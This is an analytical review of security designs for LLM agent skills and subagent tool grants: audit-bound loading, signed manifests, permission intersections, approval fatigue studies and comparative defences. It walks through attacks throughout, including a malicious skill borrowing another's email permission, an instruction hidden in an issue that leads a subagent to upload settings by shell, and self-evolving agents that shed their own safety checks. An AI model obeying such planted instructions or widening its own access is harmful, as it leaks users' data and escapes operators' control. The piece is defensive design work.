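*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system that ties the copy of a skill an agent loads to the copy that auditors examined. A developer submits a skill with a permission manifest, which lists the tools it uses, the data it needs and limits on its behaviour. SIGIL hashes the content together with the developer's identity, the previous version and the time, and uses the result as the skill's identifier. Any edit changes the identifier and requires a new audit.

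At least five auditors review the skill by whatever method they like, such as a scanner, a language model or a sandbox trial. Each votes "safe" or "unsafe", or abstains. Votes count in proportion to the auditor's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and rises when the skills they approved cause no trouble. SIGIL then calculates

safety score = (total reputation of auditors who voted "safe") / (total reputation of auditors who voted "safe" or "unsafe")

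and admits the skill if the score reaches a threshold, for example 0.6.

Suppose an attacker registers three new auditor accounts, each with a starting reputation of 100, and uses them all to vote for a malicious skill. Two established auditors with reputations of 700 and 800 vote against it. The score is 300 / 1,800, or about 0.17, so the skill fails. If every vote counted equally, it would score 0.6 and pass.

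Auditors also put down a deposit. They lose part of it when they vote against the final verdict, and those who approved a skill pay a penalty if it later proves malicious. The risk of losing part of the deposit could discourage an auditor who alone notices a subtle attack from voting against the majority. SIGIL gives such dissenters a share of the later penalties, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not cover their loss.

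The registry keeps approved skills, manifests and audit reports in a database or blockchain that reveals any alteration. A developer who wants to keep a skill private can register only its hash and store the files locally.

### What the loader checks

When the agent needs a skill, SIGIL's loader works in this order:

1. It looks up the skill in the registry, and stops if there is no approved record or the user has no right to the skill.
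2. It obtains the content. The registry usually supplies this, and the loader decrypts it if necessary and compares it with the recorded hash. If the files are stored locally, the registry supplies only the hash, and the loader stops if the local copy doesn't match.
3. It compares the skill's permissions with the user's.
4. It gives the model the skill's text and the permission limits.

The model chooses which skill to request, but it can't skip the checks. A malicious skill already in the model's context therefore can't cause another skill to load unchecked.

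Like any hash check, this would catch an edit to the skill's own files but not a change to a web page like the one in AIR's test.

### Permissions for one skill and for several

For a single skill, the loader applies a subset test:

tools(skill) ⊆ tools(user) and data(skill) ⊆ data(user)

The skill may use only tools and data that the user has already authorised. If it needs more, the loader prompts the user or rejects the skill.

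When the agent loads several skills for one request, the loader allows by default only the permissions that all of them share. If *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the skills' sets of tools, then

- allowed by default: *T*₁ ∩ … ∩ *T*ₙ
- needs the user's approval: (*T*₁ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₙ) \ (*T*₁ ∩ … ∩ *T*ₙ)

The same rule applies to data. The shared permissions must also pass the subset test.

Suppose skill A may read files and fetch web pages, and skill B may read files and send email.

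| Permission | Skill A | Skill B | When both are loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Yes | Yes | Allowed by default |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | No | Needs approval |
| Send email | No | Yes | Needs approval |

If A is malicious, it might contain instructions to email a private file to a stranger. A has no permission to send email, but B does, and the model reads both skills in the same context. A host that pooled the permissions would send the message. Under SIGIL's rule, the user gets a chance to refuse.

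The drawback is that the agent now has to ask before B can do its ordinary job. If the agent also loaded a skill that only rephrases text and needs no permissions, the three skills would have no permissions in common, and the agent would have to ask even to read a file. *SkillGuard* (2026), a related design that works with Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, uses handwritten manifests with an average of 7.4 permissions per skill. Skills for different jobs would probably share few permissions, so the rule could produce a lot of prompts.

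The rule also doesn't prevent a dangerous combination of abilities when every loaded skill has them. If A and B could both read files and send email, A could send the file without a prompt.

Shen and colleagues describe the loader as putting the permission limits in the model's context. The host would also have to enforce those limits on each tool call.

### How well SIGIL worked in tests

Shen and colleagues collected 1,079 real skills, of which 779 were malicious and 300 harmless. To test the audit, they ran six scanning methods on each skill and approved it if at least four rated it safe. This simplified committee did not use reputations or let auditors choose their own methods. The table compares the committee with SkillScan, the most accurate single method.

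| | SkillScan alone | Committee of six |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Malicious skills approved | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Harmless skills rejected | 0% | 4.5% |

The paper also reports 97.6 percent accuracy on a smaller group of 93 malicious skills, which contained openly harmful instructions or descriptions that steered the model more subtly.

The committee's advantage could disappear on a real registry. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, the committee would approve one or two of them but reject about 450 harmless skills. SkillScan would approve about six malicious skills but reject few or no harmless ones, so a registry might well prefer it. The true error rates of both could also be higher, because the researchers used scanner results to help choose and label the skills.

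The researchers made 250 altered copies of 50 harmless skills, and the loader blocked all of them. Any working hash check should do this, so the result confirms that the software works but adds little about its security. When the researchers instead submitted the altered copies as new versions, the audit rejected 95.1 percent, so about 12 would have reached the registry with a valid record.

The permission rule stopped 90.2 percent of the attacks in a test with 33 skills that tried to exploit other skills. Shen and colleagues mention only one missed case, which would mean the rule stopped 97 percent, so one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else. They add that the test doesn't cover skills that cooperate through their outputs or shared data.

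Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Loading a skill took between 51.7 and 157.6 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry. The loader's own checks accounted for less than half a millisecond of that time.

### An honest majority and an intact loader

SIGIL's security depends on honest auditors holding most of the reputation and on attackers being unable to replace the loader.

Honest auditors also have to judge skills correctly. In one simulation where 40 percent of the auditors were malicious, a malicious skill got through in only 0.84 percent of trials. But every honest auditor in that simulation recognised the attack, whereas real auditors who used the same popular scanner would tend to miss the same malicious skills.

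Auditors would probably have to rely on scanners, because major platforms receive over 500 new skills a day and five auditors per skill would mean more than 2,500 daily reviews. Shen and colleagues recognise that SIGIL needs enough auditors to review skills promptly. They also note that a fine can punish an auditor who leaks a private skill but can't prevent the leak.

SIGIL places the loader inside the AI provider's service, which should protect it from malicious software on the user's machine. However, a coding agent can usually open any file in the project. If the loader refused `release-notes`, the agent could still find its SKILL.md file while looking through the folder, and the model might follow the text even though it arrived as ordinary file content. To prevent this, the host would have to block the agent's other tools from reading skill folders. None of the six attacks in the evaluation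 has the agent read a skill file directly.

### Metere's seven steps at startup

Metere's *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* replaces the auditors with a list of signers that the agent's operator trusts. Each skill has a signed manifest with a sensitivity label, a list of capabilities, the signer's identity, a version number and a verification level. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the host takes each skill through seven steps:

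1. Read the manifest, and reject it if a field is missing or unknown.
2. Find the signer on the trusted list.
3. Verify the signature on the manifest and the content.
4. Confirm that the signer may sign skills with this sensitivity label.
5. Confirm that the user may load skills with this label.
6. Confirm that the signer may vouch for the stated verification level.
7. Register the skill's capabilities with the gate, the part of the host that controls tool calls.

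An error at any step stops the skill from loading, and the host records the reason.

The set of skills is fixed after startup, so the user has to restart the host to add another. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, a person must approve the edit, and the new version needs verification before the next session. These rules would prevent a prompt injection from quietly rewriting a trusted skill. They would also annoy people who develop skills as they work, since Claude Code currently applies their edits without a restart.

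The rule covers only edits by the agent. If another program changed a skill's files after startup, the host would be safe only if it checked the hash again or used a copy it had already verified. SIGIL handles this case better because it checks local files at every load.

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a modified version of OpenClaw with a strict mode that refuses any add-on without a valid signed manifest. The default mode loads unsigned add-ons with a warning, so users get the main protection only if they switch on strict mode. They would then lose many features, because only 28 of about 130 bundled extensions have a signed manifest. Most of the others connect to outside chat services and AI providers, which strict mode deliberately blocks.

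### Four levels of verification

The verification level determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Metere distinguishes reversible actions, which the host can undo by itself, from irreversible ones such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file on someone else's server. The host can hold reversible actions in a buffer and cancel them if something goes wrong. It treats irreversible actions as follows:

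| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions listed in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | No evidence about the skill's behaviour | A person approves each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it keeps to its manifest | No prompt |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a trial with agents that try to cause damage | No prompt, but the host compares its log with what actually changed |
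| Formal | Software has checked a proof that the skill keeps to its manifest | Same as "tested" |

A new skill starts as unverified even if its signature is valid, because a signature shows only who approved the files. The paper is inconsistent about how the host handles actions outside the manifest. In one passage the host refuses them, and in another it can ask a person.

In the trial for the "tested" level, several agents with destructive instructions take turns acting on a set of files. The host then checks that every change to the files matches an entry in its log of approved actions, and that no entry lacks a matching change.

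Metere ran 27,000 simulated sessions to test this comparison. Most contained a planted fault, such as a change without approval or an approved action on the wrong file. The comparison caught every fault and raised no false alarms, but the planted faults were the four kinds it is designed to catch.

The comparison covers only the type of action and its target. Suppose `release-notes` has permission to publish to the shop's release page. If it published the programmer's cloud password there, the change would match the log and the skill would pass. Metere acknowledges this limit. The trial also misses a skill that reads private data and leaks it without changing any of the files. It therefore tests the host's controls much more than it tests whether the skill is malicious.

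In a second experiment, language models from ten families wrote 9,724 messages, about half of them hostile, for the host to check. The open-source version blocked 76.3 percent of the hostile messages and no harmless ones. A fuller version blocked 80.2 percent, with false alarms on 0.6 percent of harmless messages. Metere attributes the misses to models that refused to write an attack or failed to produce a working one.

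Neither experiment followed real skills through the four levels or involved human users, so it is unknown how many prompts the levels would remove or whether people would consider the remaining ones more carefully.

### When prompts become automatic consent

Metere argues for reducing prompts by verifying skills first. A host can't tell in advance which actions of an unverified skill are safe, so it has to ask the user about every irreversible one. People who face constant prompts start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue, and the prompts stop providing protection. After verifying a skill, the host can limit its prompts to what the verification doesn't cover.

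The paper has no data on how people respond to prompts, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

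Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the drop during the session fits Metere's argument well.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

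The content of the prompts may matter as much as their number. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in current products show only a one-line command. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may just want a different plan, but the higher rate at least suggests that they read the plans.

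*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence against the fatigue argument. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided whether to approve each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the request.

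Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but having fewer prompts did not make them more careful. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the agent asked about.

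The session was probably too short to cause much fatigue, and Yan added participants to the second group after the initial random assignment. The study still shows that prompts can be useful when people see only a few and each one describes the action in plain language.

### Does verification justify fewer prompts?

We can roughly estimate how Metere's approach would affect human review from Anthropic's figures. If an agent asks for approval of every action, the user has about a 5 percent chance of stopping a dangerous one late in a long session. If verification has removed most of the prompts, the user might still be as alert as at the start and have a 17 percent chance of stopping it, but only if the action triggers a prompt.

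Let *q* be the share of dangerous actions that fall outside the verified manifests and still trigger a prompt. The user would stop 0.17*q* of all dangerous actions. Human review would improve only if this exceeds 0.05, which requires *q* to be above about 0.29. Nobody has measured *q*. The estimate leaves out the benefit of keeping malicious skills from loading, which could be larger.

Removing prompts late in a long session reduces safety only slightly, mainly because the user would miss most dangerous actions even with the prompts. It could reduce safety more for people like Yan's participants, who blocked more than half of the overreach when they had to approve each action.

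Metere removes the prompts too early, at the "declared" level, where the only evidence is a signer's review. This could have gone wrong with AIR's skill. Installing software seemed reasonable for that skill, so its manifest could have included permission to run programs. The auditor that mistook AIR's address for Google's might also have vouched for the skill. After AIR changed the web page, the agent could then have run the new script without asking. A narrower manifest that named the exact installation command would have helped because it would not have covered the new script.

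An automated check on each action could cover some of what verification misses. Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to compare each risky action with the user's request. In Anthropic's study, it blocked 89 percent of the planted commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it did slightly worse on real cases, missing 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

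Such a check could flag publishing a password as unrelated to writing release notes, even though the manifest allows publication. A host could use both methods, with the manifest setting firm limits and the model checking the actions within them. That seems a better basis for removing prompts than a signer's assurance alone.

### What a formal proof would establish

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to reach the "formal" level, which *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* left as an aspiration. The proof treats a skill's scripts as ordinary programs that software can analyse, and the language model as an attacker that might request any action. It therefore doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do.

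The proof combines three methods:

- **Static analysis** works out every effect that each script could have and checks that the manifest covers them all. If a script generates new code and runs it, the analysis assumes that the script could do anything, and the skill fails.
- **Restricted dispatch** makes the host accept only tool calls that the manifest covers.
- **Bounded model checking** searches all sequences of calls up to a certain length for one that changes something without a matching log entry.

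Metere gives the example of a skill that fetches web pages and summarises them. Its manifest covered fetching pages and reading from a temporary folder, but the analysis found that the script also wrote to the folder. The operator would have to add write permission to the manifest or change the script.

If all three methods succeed, they prove that the agent can't use a capability outside the manifest. BIV, the method from Wu and colleagues, compares the same two things but only estimates what a skill does. The proof depends on an analysis that never misses an effect and a host that works correctly. It also doesn't show that the permitted actions are harmless, so `release-notes` could still publish the password.

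Metere also claims that the proof stops one skill from using another's permissions, because the host holds each skill to its own manifest. This seems doubtful when the model has read both skills. If the host receives a request to send an email, it can't determine which skill's text led the model to make it. SIGIL's intersection rule avoids this problem by applying the same limits to every request.

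The published software doesn't yet meet the proof's assumptions. By default, its static analysis searches scripts for known text patterns, so it can miss an effect written in an unusual way. The network guard in *enclawed* can't detect connections made by separate programs that a script starts, and Metere advises operators to add controls in the operating system.

The default search also covers much shorter sequences than the theory requires. It tries every sequence of up to eight calls, which for ten capabilities means 11⁸, or about 214 million sequences. The theory requires around 100 calls, which would mean 11¹⁰⁰ sequences, a number with 105 digits. A program called a solver can rule out many sequences at once, but the default software doesn't use one. Metere reports 53 software tests and one demonstration skill, but no trial on malicious skills.

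The host repeats all three checks at startup, so it doesn't have to trust the publisher's results. The paper is unclear about what happens if a check fails. In one passage the host refuses to load the skill, while in another it lowers the skill to "declared". Lowering it would let the skill keep acting without prompts just after the host had failed to confirm that it keeps to its manifest. A host should refuse such a skill, or at least treat it as unverified.

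## Tool grants when a subagent is spawned

Metere's design sets an agent's skills and permissions at startup. If the agent later starts a subagent for part of the job, the host has to decide which tools the subagent gets. The main agent often needs broad access because its user has given it a broad task. Subagents usually have narrower tasks, but in Claude Code and OpenClaw they get most of the main agent's tools by default.

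### How a subagent gets its tools

In Claude Code, a developer defines a subagent in a Markdown file. The file's header must contain a name and a description, and the text below the header becomes the subagent's system prompt. When a task seems to match the description, the model calls the `Agent` tool with a summary of the task. The host starts a separate loop with its own context window, where the subagent works from the summary and returns a report.

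The header can also list the tools the subagent may use in a `tools` field. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent without this list inherits every tool available to subagents. These are the main conversation's built-in and MCP tools, minus some that the host always withholds, such as the tool for asking the user a question. The host withholds more from subagents that run in the background, as most do by default, but they keep every MCP tool and can still run shell commands, edit files, fetch web pages and load skills.

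Besides the skills assigned to it in a separate `skills` field, a subagent can find and load project, user and plugin skills, unless the developer withholds the `Skill` tool.

An OpenClaw agent starts a subagent by calling `sessions_spawn`. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, the host starts with the parent's tool policy, or that of another configured agent if the parent requested one. It then removes a fixed set of tools, including those for scheduling jobs and sending messages. The operator (the person or company running the agent) can add an allow list for subagents, which can only narrow the set of remaining tools. The fixed set doesn't include the shell tool, so without an allow list the subagent keeps any shell access that the starting policy allows.

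| When nobody lists the subagent's tools | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Main conversation's tools | Parent's or target agent's tool policy |
| Always removed | A short list, and more in the background | A fixed list |
| Shell access | Kept | Kept if the starting policy allows it |
| Skills | Can find and load them | No separate rule in the tool policy |
| MCP servers | All their tools kept | No separate rule in the tool policy |
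| Further subagents | Up to three layers | Until depth 5 |

Claude Code handles mistakes in a subagent definition inconsistently. It usually refuses to start the subagent if nothing on the `tools` list matches a real tool, but it ignores unknown field names without reporting an error. If a developer types `tool` instead of `tools`, or uses the `allowed-tools` field from a SKILL.md file, the definition has no tool list and the subagent inherits every tool. The host should refuse to load a definition with an unknown field, since the developer may have meant it as a restriction.

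### A rule for the subagent's grants

An admission check at this point could apply one rule:

grants(child) ⊆ grants(parent) ∩ needs(task) ∩ policy(operator)

A subagent may have a grant only if its parent has it, the task requires it and the operator allows it. SIGIL's rule for skills loaded together also uses an intersection, but it compares skills rather than agents.

The comparison has to cover the limits on each grant as well as the tool's name. Suppose the main agent must ask before every file edit. Anthropic lets a subagent's definition set a mode that accepts edits automatically, so the subagent would have the same editing tool with fewer restrictions, but Claude Code ignores a definition that would switch off all permission prompts. A stricter host would let the subagent make a call without asking only if the main agent could do the same.

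The host should apply the rule every time it starts a subagent. Claude Code detects an edited definition within a few seconds and uses it for the next delegation, so a check at the start of the session could miss a change.

### A research subagent with shell access

Suppose the programmer asks which changes since the last release altered the shop's database. The main agent delegates the search to a subagent called `researcher`. The subagent's definition has no tool list but adds an MCP server that can query the live database. The company lets the main agent fetch web pages but wants to forbid subagents from doing so.

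| Tool | Parent has it? | Task needs it? | Operator allows it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and search files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Granted |
| Search issues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Granted |
| Run shell commands | Yes | No | Yes | Removed by the task's needs |
| Query the live database | No | Yes | Yes | Removed by the parent's grants |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | Yes | No | Removed by the operator's policy |

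If `researcher` inherited the parent's tools and the host also connected the extra server, it would get all five tools. An attacker could then hide an instruction in an issue telling the subagent to upload the project's settings file, which it could do with a single shell command. With only the two granted tools, the subagent has no direct way to send the file anywhere.

Removing the shell also makes the other two limits effective. A subagent with a shell could download a web page through the command line and might be able to reach the database if it found a password. Anthropic once wrote in its documentation that an example "safe-researcher" subagent with tools for reading, searching and running shell commands couldn't edit or write files. It has since corrected this to say that such a subagent can still change files through the shell.

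In this example, only the limit set by the task's needs removed the shell, and that limit is the hardest of the three to automate. A host can look up the parent's grants and the operator's policy, but deciding what the task needs takes judgment. A developer can decide in advance by writing a list of allowed tools for each kind of subagent. The main model could also propose a list when it delegates a task. That model might already have read malicious text, but under the rule its proposal could only remove tools, so at worst it would leave in place a tool that the parent's grants and the operator's policy already allow.

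The task limit also means that `researcher` will have to return an incomplete answer if it needs to run a program to read an unusual file format.

Narrow grants also don't fully protect the main agent, which still has a shell and could receive the attacker's instruction through the subagent's report. Claude Code adds a header to the report stating that instructions inside it carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates Claude Code's own messages, but it doesn't check whether the content is malicious. The main agent's tool calls therefore still need checking.

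### When a child can do more than its parent

Claude Code doesn't always limit a subagent to its parent's tools. A subagent's definition can add MCP servers that the main conversation lacks, and the database server in the example uses this documented feature. The feature's legitimate purpose is to keep the tools' descriptions out of the main agent's limited context window. A host could preserve that benefit by having the user approve the server for the whole session, then registering its tools only with the subagent.

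Before version 2.1.238, Claude Code loaded servers from a project's subagent files without checking whether the user trusted the folder. It now requires the user to trust the folder that holds the file, and trusting a parent folder isn't enough. It also ignores servers defined in subagents that come with plugins. Both rules reduce the risk from strangers' files, but neither compares the subagent with the agent that spawned it.

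Nested subagents may have a similar gap. Anthropic advises developers to withhold the `Agent` tool from a reviewer that should stay read-only. This implies that a read-only subagent could otherwise start one that can write.

OpenClaw comes closer to the rule. A parent agent's tool restrictions also apply to another configured agent it calls, unless the operator makes an exception. In OpenClaw's example, an `intake` agent can't run commands or edit files but may delegate work to a `coder` agent that can. The operator has to name `coder` in the configuration, and the model can't request the exception.

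This division of work is sensible because `intake` can read messages from outside without having a shell. But `coder` receives its task from an agent that may have read an attacker's message. The exception is much safer if `coder` checks each action against the original user's request instead of relying on `intake`'s description of it.

### What existing defences check

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, March 2026) describes a security layer that includes a check on subagent creation. PRISM raises a session's risk score when it finds suspicious text, and the score expires after a set time. At a low score, PRISM warns the model not to obey instructions in outside content. At a higher score it blocks risky tools, and at a still higher score it blocks new subagents.

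The check depends on what has already happened in the session, not on the tools the subagent would receive. In a session with no earlier warnings, `researcher` would start with its shell. When OpenClaw itself starts, PRISM only restores saved risk scores, so that restarting doesn't clear them.

Li tested PRISM on 80 cases written for the purpose. The full system blocked 42 of 44 attacks and wrongly flagged five of 36 harmless cases. Without its separate tool-policy component, it blocked only 24 attacks. The difference of 18 equals the number of tool-abuse cases, such as requests from unauthorised callers and dangerous shell commands, and the policy component blocked all of these. Fixed rules on tool access therefore produced much of the benefit, at least against attacks they were designed for. Li gives no separate result for the subagent check.

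In April, *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended the team's earlier lifecycle model. As in that model, the host would check add-ons and settings at initialization, then produce a list of approved capabilities for later stages. The working prototype covers less, checking for malicious skills and unsafe settings before the host builds a prompt.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' two case studies, a skill's description doesn't match its files. The initialization layer's confidence is too low to block the skill, so it records a warning. When the agent later tries to read a sensitive file, the warning contributes to a stricter policy that blocks the read. They report no detection or false-alarm rates. They also don't describe comparing a subagent's grants with its parent's, although a host could do this at the same point.

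*SkillGuard*, from June, comes closest to a working system of grants. When a skill loads, it adds the permissions in the skill's manifest to the session's policy. It then maps each tool call to a general capability, such as reading a file or posting to the web, and checks whether the policy allows it. For shell commands, a second model reads the command and any scripts it refers to and lists the capabilities they need. In one test, SkillGuard blocked a supposed backup script that tried to send a document to an outside server, because the skill had no permission to post to the web.

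The researchers tested 50 skills, each with two kinds of malicious instruction, on three agents. Attacks succeeded in 108 of 300 runs without SkillGuard and 58 with it. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used permissions the skill legitimately needed. For example, an email skill could forward the whole inbox to a stranger because it already had permission to send email.

SkillGuard requires permission to delegate to a subagent, but its grants apply to the whole session. A subagent would presumably have the same grants as its parent, including any that its own task didn't require.

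| Defence | What happens at startup or spawning | State of the work | Evidence for this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Blocks a new subagent if the session's risk score is high | Built | None separate from the whole system |
| AgentWard | Checks skills and settings | Partly built | One case study |
| AgentWard's capability list | Would set limits for later stages | Proposed | None |
| SkillGuard | Adds a skill's permissions to the session when it loads | Built | 300 attack runs with and without the system |

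None of these systems compares a new subagent's tools with all three limits.

### Do excess permissions accumulate?

Some agents keep the tools they write and use them again in later sessions. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that excess permission at startup is especially dangerous in such agents. Their argument has four steps:

1. The agent starts with more access than it needs.
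2. It creates or installs tools that use this access.
3. It keeps tools that help it complete tasks, and tends to drop safety checks that slow it down.
4. Later versions of the agent inherit the tools and permissions and combine them in new ways.

Lin and colleagues call the result a "privilege ratchet", in which the risk can grow but never shrink. For example, an agent that can read files might add a tool for sending email. Each ability is useful alone, but together they let the agent send out private files.

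The evidence mostly concerns harmful content rather than permissions. Lin and colleagues tested 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed to modify itself, and reported that all 40 harmful payloads persisted. They also reported that its security scanner blocked one of the 40, which contradicts that count, but nearly all the attacks succeeded on either figure. They cite another study in which agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created or reused vulnerable tools in over 76 percent of cases. Neither result measures how an agent's permissions change over time.

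An agent can also gain new tools without gaining new permissions. If it writes a script for uploading files, the host can still deny the script network access. Excess access at startup matters because any later tool could use it, even if the first ones don't.

An agent's permissions can also shrink if the host lets them expire. If an agent gains two grants per session and none expire, it has 100 extra grants after 50 sessions. If each grant instead lasts five sessions, it never has more than ten extra grants at once. Permissions therefore build up because of how the host manages grants, and a host can prevent this.

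Expiry works only if renewal requires a new decision. If the host renewed a grant whenever the agent used it, a malicious tool could keep its access by running regularly. The agent also must not be able to change the expiry dates or the program that enforces them. Lin and colleagues are right that an agent may remove its own safety checks when they get in the way, which is a reason to keep the checks in a host and policy file that the agent can't edit.

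Revoking a tool has to remove it from subagents that already exist. OpenClaw recomputes its fixed list of forbidden tools on every turn, even for a resumed subagent. In Claude Code, a resumed subagent keeps the tool set from its first run, so editing its definition may not take a tool away. A deny rule in the settings should be more reliable, because it applies to both the main conversation and its subagents.

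SkillGuard's permission format includes an expiry date, but the experiments didn't test expiring grants. PRISM's form of expiry is less helpful because it lowers a session's suspicion level over time but leaves the session's tools unchanged.

Expiry can't retrieve a stolen password or repair a malicious tool in the agent's library. If the operator later restored network access for a good reason, the malicious tool could use it again. Self-evolving agents therefore need to recheck their stored tools before each renewal. With this check added, the argument no longer shows that risk must grow, but it still gives a good reason to start with few permissions.

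Permissions can accumulate in ordinary agents too. When a background subagent in Claude Code needs approval, the prompt appears in the main session. If the user approves the action for the rest of the session, Claude Code also applies that approval to the main conversation. A user who meant to help `researcher` with one job could therefore give the main agent the same permission. It would be safer to limit the approval to that subagent and have it expire when the job ends.

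### The case for broad defaults

Broad access helps subagents finish their work. The tools a task will need are often hard to predict, and in Claude Code a subagent that lacks a tool can't ask the user about it. It may return a partial answer or try another approach, which takes extra time.

The SkillGuard experiments give some idea of the size of that downside. The table combines both kinds of attack, but the task results come only from runs with the subtler kind.

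| Agent | Successful attacks, without and with SkillGuard | Tasks completed, without and with SkillGuard | Average time, without and with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 67 and 45 of 100 | 39 and 39 of 42 | 258 and 343 seconds |
| Codex CLI | 36 and 10 of 100 | 40 and 32 of 41 | 190 and 365 seconds |
| Claude Code | 5 and 3 of 100 | 29 and 29 of 41 | 338 and 193 seconds |

Successful attacks fell most with Codex, but it completed eight fewer tasks and took almost twice as long, partly because it made new plans after each refusal. Claude Code tended to stop when refused, which saved time. The researchers suggest missing permissions caused some of the failures, even though they had studied each skill before writing its manifest. Developers in a hurry would probably leave out more permissions. The agents ran on small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, so stronger models might handle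 refusals better.

Broad defaults also reduce the number of approval prompts if the host approves actions in advance. This helps because people become less careful as prompts multiply, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. But a host can avoid prompts just as well by leaving a tool out, since the subagent can't request a tool it doesn't have. Reducing prompts therefore isn't a reason to prefer broad permission to a short tool list.

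The best default set of tools depends on the subagent's job. Claude Code gives read-only tools to its built-in subagents for exploring code and planning, while its general-purpose subagent gets every tool available to subagents. A custom subagent whose definition doesn't list tools also gets all of them, even if its description mentions only research. A safer host would start such subagents with tools for reading and searching, and require the developer to request a shell explicitly.

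If a subagent needed another tool, it could return a request to the host. The host would check the request against the parent's grants and the operator's policy, and ask the user only if the request passed both checks. The new grant would last until the subagent finished. This would cause some delays, and users might still approve requests too readily, but `researcher` would no longer get a shell just because nobody had written a list of its tools.
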